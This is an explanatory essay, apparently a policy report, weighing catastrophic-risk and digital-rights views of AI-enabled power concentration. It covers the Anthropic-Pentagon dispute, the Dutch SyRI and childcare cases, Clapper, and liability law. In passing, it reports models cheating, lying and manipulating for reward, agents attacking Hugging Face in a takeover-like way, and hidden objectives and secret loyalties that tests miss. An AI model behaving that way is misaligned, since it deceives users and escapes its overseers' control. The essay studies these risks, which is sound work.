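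Part of Christiano's evidence is how current models behave. Training produces models that pursue high scores, and they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Those are large exceptions, because a takeover requires an AI that seeks power and can also break out.

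### Where the two camps meet and part

If nonplus is right, catastrophic-risk thinkers should see the state as the main human danger, as digital-rights groups already do. The two groups would still worry about different things. A police force that wrongly arrests hundreds of people does not affect nonplus's figure, and neither does a dictatorship confined to one country or a ruling party of several thousand officials whom nobody can remove.

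Rights groups can point to harm at that smaller scale without forecasting anything. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites scores from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that measures how democratic countries are. By 2024 the average person's level of democracy had fallen to its 1985 level. V-Dem counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, the first time in twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. Almost 40 per cent of the world's people live in countries becoming more autocratic, and about 5 per cent in countries becoming more democratic. Much of this decline came before today's AI, so it is better evidence about the governments that will use AI than about AI's effect on them.

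The two largest routes also give reasons for conflicting policies. Someone worried about an autocracy pulling ahead has a reason to help democratic governments get better AI quickly, while someone worried about a democratic leader and an AI company has a reason to keep the best AI out of that leader's hands, which is much closer to what rights groups want. The split between these two routes is therefore more useful for choosing a policy than the total of 23 per cent.

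### AlgorithmWatch's objections

Rights groups usually begin with a documented abuse, then ask who was responsible and which rule failed. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) defend this approach in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they reject how longtermists and effective altruists measure them. Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.

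Expected utility theory ranks choices by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Ideally, those probabilities come from repeated trials, such as coin flips. There are no repeated trials of superintelligence, so any percentage given for its risks is only someone's opinion, and even one expert's opinion can vary widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited living AI scientists, giving a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere putting "the existential threat" at more than 50 per cent, though the two questions may differ slightly.

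Their account of the theory is too narrow. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices meet certain rules of consistency acts as if maximising expected utility with personal probabilities. Rights lawyers rely on personal probabilities too. A judge who signs a search warrant has decided that there is probable cause in one particular case. But courts have seen many searches and can learn how often a search finds anything. Forecasters of superintelligence have no comparable record, so their numbers deserve much less trust, even if it makes sense to use them.

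The second objection is to multiplying those numbers by an enormous future population. Suppose a trillion people will live after this century. A measure that reduces the chance of permanent tyranny by one in a million would protect a million of them on average, more than a court order certain to free 100,000 people. If the reduction were one in a billion, the measure would protect only a thousand people on average, far fewer than the court order would free. Nobody can tell those two reductions apart, yet the choice between the measure and the court order depends on which is correct.

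nonplus's estimate does not need this multiplication. If a tiny group ruled a population the size of today's, about eight billion, an 11.5 per cent chance would mean 920 million people on average, without counting any later generation. Even if the estimate were twenty times too high, the figure would be 46 million. The weight of the argument then falls on the probability itself. One in a million seems far too low, since many leaders have tried to rule for life, but how much AI would help them is still a guess.

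Loi and colleagues also argue that this arithmetic implicitly gives less weight to moral views that do not fit into it. On a rights-based view, violating one person's basic rights is wrong even if others gain, so an agency can't justify detaining an innocent person by pointing to benefits for future generations. This is a good objection to letting large numbers override present rights, but a weaker one to working to prevent takeover, because a permanent tyranny would violate almost everyone's rights. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world.

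### The path through democratic decline

Their most interesting objection is that these calculations may favour dangers with short, simple causes. They describe a longer path in which human rights violations erode democracy, the erosion makes societies less able to act together, and they then fail to deal with threats to their existence. They call this about as plausible a path to civilisational collapse as misaligned AI, and say longtermists give it far less attention.

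"About as plausible" is itself a probability judgement, but without a number that anyone could check. A longer chain also has more steps that could fail. If each of the three steps had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would happen one time in eight.

The first step can fail because people resist. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment research paper, describes AI as giving authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helping activists organise and expose corruption. The second step is doubtful between countries, since the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox. It is more convincing within a country, because a government that silences its judges and journalists also silences people who might have revealed that a powerful AI system was unsafe.

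Catastrophic-risk thinkers have paid some attention to this path. Five months before the position paper, Forethought described three routes to a coup, one of which is elected leaders dismantling checks and balances. The position paper also acknowledges in an endnote that MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges ahead. The complaint about neglect is fairer for funding. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Hadshar knew of only one public grant programme on AI-enabled power concentration that September, and it was worth $4 million.

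They also point out that treating superintelligence as a given can hide the fact that building it is a political choice. This problem applies directly to nonplus's conditions, but nonplus states them openly, so readers can reject them. Christiano wants to slow down now, and Bensinger and colleagues call for aggressive government action, so neither treats the future as fixed. But a conditional estimate is easy to quote without its condition, which makes "23 per cent" sound like an unconditional forecast.

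The rights-first method also has a gap, since it relies on documented cases and so will give no warning of the first AI-enabled coup. Loi and colleagues partly accept the need for other methods. They are open to forecasting as long as it doesn't push aside justice and autonomy. They also say it would take empirical research to show whether longtermists undervalue long causal chains. Nobody in the dispute has yet supplied that research.

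### Can a government still stop a company?

The case for ranking company leaders below heads of government depends on officials noticing that a company is becoming too powerful and acting in time. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, is less confident that they will. Software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws that other AI can discover, and she expects auditors, police and eventually every military to need AI for protection against AI. The top few companies are currently within a few months of one another, so governments can compare their products. If one pulled far ahead, the government might have to rely on that company's AI to find out what the company was doing.

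Some governments are already giving up part of their ability to check on AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. He concludes that the industry's self-regulation has become state policy. The government keeps its other powers, so the accord does more to weaken the claim that officials would see the danger than the claim that they could stop it.

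Other governments depend on companies they do not regulate at home. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that text written by a language model has entered a British act of parliament, and that officials chose not to publicise it. Models built on American or Chinese technology also summarise ministers' briefings and draft officials' emails. Most of Dunn's sources are anonymous, and he describes a dependence that a company could exploit, but no case of one doing so.

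### When the state and the company are partners

nonplus doubts that company leaders could take power, because the government should stop them. An alliance between a president and an AI company would remove that obstacle. The president would gain technical skill that he could not easily build himself, and he would need few partners. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. That concentration gives a few executives leverage over a government, but it also makes them easier to pressure because there are so few of them.

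Governments and companies may have similar reasons to cooperate. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that large technology firms and populist movements both distrust regulators, independent courts and international bodies, though for different reasons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how power could become concentrated without a coup. People keep voting for whichever candidate offers the most material benefits and are content because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what the public hears. It would then make little sense to ask whether the government or the companies had taken over.

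There is little evidence so far of an alliance between a political leader and AI companies. IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026) reports a December warning by the commentator David Rothkopf. A week earlier, American regulators had allowed Elon Musk's SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for a computing network in orbit, and had authorised a clinical trial for his brain-implant company, Neuralink. The article notes that neither decision establishes that Musk received improper favours or that Trump intervened. Ordinary lobbying could also explain friendly regulation. The evidence would be stronger if a company received privileged exemptions in return for giving a leader private control over its models.

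The same administration that signed the accord had moved to blacklist Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons. If a government has to threaten a company, the two are not yet partners, although a successful threat could force the company to cooperate.

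## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

Anthropic kept its limits despite the threat against it, and sued. By late 2026, one federal court had ruled for the company and another against it. The dispute is a rare public test of whether a company can, and should be able to, restrict how a government uses the company's AI.

### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed, much of it undisputed. In March 2025 the Department of War started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. Its staff could use the models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but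 not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Officials accepted those terms at the time. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the department demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove his objection to autonomous weapons but would strengthen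 his legal objection to surveillance.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would ever hold "veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to the military. Alternatively, he might treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the limits.

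Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the four-page assessment behind it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

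### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 supply chain security law |
| What else Anthropic challenged | Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Nothing beyond the designation |
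| Risk the statute covers, as the court read it | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | A supplier's control over how a system works, whatever its motive |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin held that § 3252 concerns hidden attacks, but Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. Michael's assessment had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the department's prompts or change a model after delivery. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try the same thing, so the only concern specific to Anthropic was the department's lack of trust in it.

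Michael had tied that distrust to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. At the hearing she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not say yes or no. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

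In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

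Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The 2018 law covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the law could apply to a supplier without a bad motive. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling and no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

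The statutes' wording explains much of the split, but the courts also read the government's motives differently. Lin thought officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic. The D.C. majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential. Lin had more evidence of punishment, since her case included Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic, which the government admitted no statute authorised.

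The courts also focused on different kinds of restriction. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. Claude's training, by contrast, can make it refuse requests that the contract allows. Lin discussed a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in battle, but the majority gave the department wide latitude to decide which risks to accept.

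Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. A week later 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding reasons for it, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports.

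The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are a small sample.

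### Who should decide what the military may do with AI?

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic refused. The Pentagon's better argument is about who decides doubtful cases. If a missile-defence system had to fire faster than a person could approve each shot, whether that counted as lethal autonomous warfare would depend on how someone read Anthropic's contract. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier the military depends on cannot keep control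 over lawful uses.

This is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, but a poor reason to tell contractors to avoid Anthropic altogether. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but it invoked a law that the Yale blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. Michael's account of the dispute is also broader than the court record. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on CNBC on 20 November he called Anthropic "definitely" a supply chain risk and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Lin found that Anthropic had held out for only two restrictions in the negotiations.

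Anthropic's position is narrower than Hegseth's talk of a veto suggests. Amodei accepts that the military makes military decisions, and says the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That distinction works better for a programme to track millions of Americans, which someone has to plan in advance, than for weapons. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the company would sometimes have been involved in operational decisions.

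The rights groups support Anthropic's freedom to refuse, but they do not want companies to set the rules. EFF (2026) argues that developers make expressive choices when they build a language model, so forcing a company to remove its guardrails compels speech. The ACLU and CDT asked the D.C. Circuit to grant Anthropic interim protection. In a separate article, EFF objects to privacy depending on "the whims of CEOs" and says Congress and the courts should set the limits. EFF quotes Amodei agreeing that this is Congress's job. The House passed a bill in 2024 to close the data-purchase gap, but the Senate blocked it.

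EFF's speech argument could later work against its own side. If a model's guardrails are protected expression, a developer could use the same argument to resist a law requiring its models to refuse unlawful surveillance. The developer might lose, since courts allow some laws that burden speech, but Congress could avoid the problem by limiting how the government uses AI rather than telling companies what to build.

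Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, calls the company's approach "reverse regulation" because a private firm is setting rules for a public institution. He agrees with both limits and considers the designation an abuse of power. But nobody elected Anthropic's board, and a new chief executive could quietly drop the limits. Gantt notes that the company had already weakened its own safety policy under competitive pressure, and he expected shareholders to make costly principles harder to keep. Anthropic went public on 19 November, so it is too early to tell whether he was right about shareholders.

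He also doubts that Anthropic could enforce its terms in classified systems. Lin's findings support him, since the company cannot see what the department asks Claude to do. A contract can therefore restrain an honest agency, but it does little against officials who are prepared to lie unless their employees are willing to report a breach.

Gantt's most interesting claim is that a company's limits on the use of its AI weaken the pressure for laws that would do the same. FISA, the 1978 surveillance law, followed the Church Committee's exposure of domestic spying, whereas a contract that quietly prevented an abuse would give voters nothing to protest. The dispute gives this claim mixed support. It became front-page news, yet by late November Congress had not closed the data-purchase gap. Removing the company's limits would have left Americans less protected in the meantime, and the public reaction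 might not have led to a law.

### What each camp should want from the case

Digital-rights groups have reason to welcome Anthropic's refusal to help with surveillance, but one company's refusal offers limited protection. Anthropic's surveillance limit covers only Americans, and its terms expressly allowed foreign intelligence work. The limit also applies only to Anthropic's models. Within hours of the Pentagon cutting ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military with AI. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Even if Anthropic won both cases, the department could use another company's model for the same surveillance.

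These groups should prefer a statute that courts can enforce and that binds every agency, whichever supplier it uses. Neither lawsuit could produce one. The judges decided whether the government had treated a supplier lawfully, and did not have to decide whether it may use AI to assemble profiles of Americans from purchased data. Lin's ruling protects a company that objects to such a programme, but gives no new protection to the people being profiled.

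Catastrophic-risk thinkers have a different reason to like the refusal. An alliance between a president and a leading AI company was one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate, and here a company refused part of what such an alliance would require. This is a weaker check than a refusal by soldiers, because the president needs only one capable supplier to cooperate and can go to a more willing company if several can do the work. A company that is the only capable supplier can constrain him by refusing, but its chief executive then has a power over the state that nobody gave him.

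The same thinkers should also take one part of the Pentagon's complaint seriously. Michael warned of a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", which resemble the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear. Lin had good reason to find this charge against Anthropic baseless, and the department's own tests had found no sabotage. But those tests mainly check how a model responds to prompts, which was not enough to find the hidden objective in the experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite. A department worried about sabotage would do better to demand access to training data from every supplier than to exclude the one that had openly stated its limits.

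The catastrophic-risk account therefore supports an arrangement in which neither the president nor a chief executive can decide alone what military AI will do. Davidson and colleagues recommend published model specs, outside audits and multiple suppliers, which would all help achieve this. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it harder. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might stop Claude from performing functions the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary". A developer that trained its model to refuse illegal orders could face the same treatment whenever it and the department disagreed about the law.

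The 17 former officials warned that companies cannot keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. The ruling may also reward the wrong companies, because a chief executive who planned to misuse military AI would have no reason to argue over two contract clauses. He could accept "all lawful uses", pass the department's tests and say nothing to the press.

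## Should law repair harm afterwards or prevent harm that cannot be undone?

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because it knew what officials had done to it, and Judge Lin could undo part of the damage by ruling against them. Someone on a secret watchlist doesn't know what officials have done, and the subjects of a permanent dictatorship would have neither that knowledge nor a judge who could undo the damage. Rights groups put much of their effort into redress for people already harmed, while catastrophic-risk thinkers want the law to act earlier because they fear harms that nobody could repair. Two Dutch cases and an American one illustrate how far redress can go.

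### SyRI: a court stops a system

In 2014 the Netherlands gave a legal basis to SyRI, a system for finding people who might be cheating on benefits, taxes or employment rules. Local councils, the tax office and other bodies could ask the social affairs minister to link their files. The software gave people points for each warning sign in the linked data, and more points for rarer signs. One sign was having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined anyone who scored above a threshold, and the minister could then send a "risk report" to the agencies, which had two years to use it. People learned about their own reports only if they asked.

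Civil-liberties groups sued the Dutch state over SyRI in March 2018 and won almost two years later. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to intrude on private life and did not condemn risk profiling in general, but they objected that nobody outside the government could check the warning signs or the model. The state admitted that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court could not tell whether the software picked people out for being poor or having an immigrant background. No independent body reviewed a project before it began. The court therefore ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

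The groups won without showing that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. Dutch law lets organisations sue to protect a general interest, so the court could examine the whole system. It turned away two individual claimants because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data.

The people in the targeted neighbourhoods gained less from the case. The court refused to order the state to publish the risk models, since a separate procedure existed for requesting them. It also refused to order the deletion of all the data, because whether data should be deleted might differ from person to person. The state paid €3,250.51 towards the costs of the case, and nobody received compensation. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from the Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls the ruling a clear victory for residents. That is fair with regard to the future, though parliament could still pass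 another law. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved wider data-sharing between agencies, under a bill that opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### The childcare scandal: a state tries to pay

The Dutch tax office had meanwhile done far more damage with a different system. According to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024), it used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud, which led to false accusations against thousands of parents. Officials made the errors much worse by stopping parents' benefits and demanding back everything they had ever received, sometimes over the smallest mistake.

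DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit scandal compensation plan will go ahead* (2024) reports that more than 50,000 parents were wrongly accused. Citing a parliamentary inquiry, DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that marriages broke up, families lost their homes, and social workers removed over 1,600 children of parents caught up in the scandal. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

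The state then offered each affected household a flat €30,000 in compensation and took over or cancelled €887 million in debts and arrears. By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward and officials had recognised 33,335 of them as victims, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Some families could claim more through a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which calculated their individual losses. This added an average of €128,000 to their other compensation. The finance ministry briefly halted that scheme in May 2024, after the broadcaster NOS reported that the total bill could reach €14 billion.

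Compensation has been slow, and some of it has gone to the wrong people. NL Times' *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene* (2025) reports a committee's warning that full recovery for all the parents could take 15 to 20 years. A child whom social workers took away at four could be an adult before her parents' case closes. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims had received €30,000 or more, at least €600 million in total. NRC relied on seven unnamed sources and on internal emails and memos. The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding, but said it could not give a figure without reassessing every file.

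When the recovery operation began, officials widely assumed that the records of letters sent to parents were incomplete, so the government decided to believe parents who said they had never received one. This was kinder than repeating the original mistake, but an agency without a reliable record of what it did has to guess when it offers redress, which is why the case matters for AI.

The Dutch state could afford to pay compensation, and it had a free press and a parliament that forced it to. The case is therefore close to the best that redress can do for tens of thousands of people, but it still could not give families back the years they had lost.

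### Clapper: nobody can prove the harm

Redress is hardest to get when the government keeps the harm secret. A group of lawyers, journalists and human-rights organisations challenged Section 702, the programme for collecting foreigners' messages, on the day Congress created it in 2008. They regularly spoke to people abroad whom American intelligence might want to monitor, including relatives of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

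American federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could put right. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), five of the nine justices decided that a feared injury counts only if it is "certainly impending". They said that the plaintiffs were guessing at each of five steps:

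1. The government would target their foreign contacts.
2. It would use Section 702 to do so, not some other power.
3. The surveillance court would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. The plaintiffs' own conversations would be among those intercepted.

If each step had a 90 per cent chance, all five would happen 59 per cent of the time. But the plaintiffs held many conversations, and one interception would be enough to injure them. If the government had only a 1 per cent chance of intercepting each conversation, and the chances were independent, it would have a more than 99 per cent chance of intercepting at least one of 500. Justice Stephen Breyer made a similar point in his dissent, without the arithmetic. The government had already intercepted some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving a client of one of the lawyers under an older, narrower law, and Breyer thought it would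 very likely intercept some of the plaintiffs' communications under the new one.

The plaintiffs also said that they had already spent money to avoid surveillance, for example by travelling to meet people in person. The majority replied that people cannot create standing by harming themselves out of fear. It also rejected the argument that these plaintiffs should be allowed to sue because otherwise nobody could challenge the law. It pointed to other checks: the surveillance court reviews the programme's procedures, a company that receives an order can contest it, and prosecutors must notify a defendant if they use the evidence against him. Notifying defendants works badly as a check if investigators hide where a lead came from, as the ACLU and CDT say they sometimes do.

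The majority had a good reason for caution. If the government had to tell a judge in private whether it was listening to a plaintiff, a terrorist could find out whether he was under surveillance by suing and seeing whether the judge dismissed the case. The Dutch approach avoids this problem because a court can review a programme without asking whose data are in it.

In the United States, a few months after *Clapper*, Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its customers' call records. The ACLU was a customer, so it could prove that the government had collected its records, and it won its 2015 case against the programme. It could not have won without the leak.

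Standing is a much bigger obstacle for anyone who fears a takeover. A citizen who sued today to stop an AI developer from building a secretly loyal system would have to argue that the developer might build one, that auditors might miss its hidden loyalty, that the army might buy it and that someone might use it to seize power. No judge who applied *Clapper* would hear the case, and hearing it would be odd, since almost any citizen could bring the same suit. Individuals cannot get such precautions from a court, so legislators or regulators have to take them.

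### Why redress fails after a lasting takeover

Compensation is possible only if somebody can pay it. The Dutch state could plan to spend billions compensating tens of thousands of families because everyone else kept paying taxes. If a company's AI system disempowered a whole country, or the whole world, the victims would include the taxpayers, and the company's assets would be tiny compared with the loss.

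Repair also needs a court that can act against the person responsible. A ruler who had taken lasting control could dismiss the judges or ignore their rulings. Reunified Germany compensated people whom East Germany had imprisoned for political reasons, but only because the regime had fallen. Victims of a regime that had removed the usual causes of its own fall could not collect compensation.

Many victims would have no claim to bring. People born under the regime could not sue beforehand, and afterwards they could not easily show what they had lost, since they would never have lived any other way. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to litigate, because there might be no unlawful act and no single defendant.

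The threat of punishment can still deter some attempts to seize power, because anyone who tries and fails faces prison. Davidson and colleagues think many potential plotters would act only if success looked easy. But the threat weakens as the chance of success rises, so it deters least in the cases that catastrophic-risk thinkers fear most.

### The precaution that does not pay

Liability law is also supposed to prevent harm, because a company that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid it. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell showed that this incentive can fail when a defendant is "judgment proof", meaning that it cannot pay all that it owes.

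In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm chooses how much to spend on precautions, *x*, and the chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. The accident would do harm *h*, the firm owns assets *y*, and *q* is the chance that somebody sues if harm occurs. Society does best if the firm minimises

x + p(x) × h,

which is the cost of the precaution plus the expected harm. The firm minimises

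x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

because it pays only if someone sues, and never more than it has.

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion can spend $2 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the catastrophe happens, someone is certain to sue.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1,000 billion | $50 billion |
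| Expected loss without the precaution | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $1 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Reduction in expected loss | $9 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Net result | $7 billion gain | $1.55 billion loss |

The firm declines, although the precaution is worth more than four times its cost. The firm would buy it only if its own value were at least $222 billion, since 0.9 per cent of that is $2 billion. A few technology companies are worth far more, so liability could still influence them in a case like this one. If there were only a 50 per cent chance that anyone could trace the harm to the firm and sue, the threshold would double to $444 billion.

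A negligence rule, which makes the firm liable only if it was careless, helps a little. A firm that takes proper care then owes nothing, so the precaution would save it the whole $0.5 billion instead of $0.45 billion. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that the incentive to take care is stronger for this reason. In the example, though, the rule lowers the firm's threshold only from $222 billion to $200 billion.

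The calculation leaves out that the firm's executives would live through the catastrophe too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. It also treats the catastrophe as an accident. For a chief executive who planned a takeover, success would not be a loss, and *q* would then be zero because nobody could sue.

### Can liability be repaired?

A court cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, but it can after a smaller accident caused by the same careless behaviour. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed letting juries add punitive damages to the award for the smaller accident, large enough to cover the catastrophe that the company had risked.

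Whether this works depends on how often small accidents give warning of large ones. In the example, the firm would escape paying $950 billion of the $1 trillion, and 1 per cent of that is $9.5 billion. If the chance of a warning accident is 50 per cent, the award must be $19 billion for the firm's expected bill to be $9.5 billion. The table assumes that the precaution also cuts the chance of a warning accident by nine-tenths, and it leaves out ordinary compensation for that accident.

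| Chance of a warning accident | Award needed | What the firm can pay | What the precaution saves the firm | Does it pay for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $19 billion | $19 billion | $9 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $95 billion | $50 billion | $4.95 billion | Yes |
| 2% | $475 billion | $50 billion | $1.35 billion | No |

Even an award that the firm could not pay in full would change its behaviour in the second case, which makes the proposal stronger than it first looks. It is weakest against secret loyalties, which would give few warnings. American courts would also have to allow larger punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that these should rarely reach ten times the ordinary compensation. If the warning accident did $100 million of damage, that would limit the award to less than $1 billion, and the precaution would save the firm about $0.9 billion even in the first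 case.

Weil also suggests compulsory insurance. Firms would not buy enough cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Without the precaution, a fair premium for the full $1 trillion would be $10 billion, while the uninsured firm expects to lose only $0.5 billion. If the law required the firm to insure, the precaution would cut its premium to $1 billion and easily pay for itself.

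This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. Shavell points out that insurers can verify equipment more easily than behaviour, and that a firm whose premium does not depend on its conduct has less reason to be careful. An insurer could check that a developer had secured a model's parameters, but would find it much harder to check whether the model had a hidden goal. No insurer could pay $1 trillion, although in the example cover of $222 billion would be enough to change the firm's decision. The American nuclear industry has had compulsory insurance since 1957, but the same law caps what reactor operators owe, and there is a risk that AI companies might ask for a similar deal.

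Current liability law is far from these proposals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let victims ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, judges would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the harmful output. These rules would have helped people like the Dutch parents, who could not examine the system used to accuse them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

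The EU did revise its general law on defective products, which now covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. Victims need not prove fault, but the law compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Discrimination, loss of privacy and purely financial loss do not count on their own, so a parent whom an algorithm wrongly accused of fraud would usually have to seek compensation under another law.

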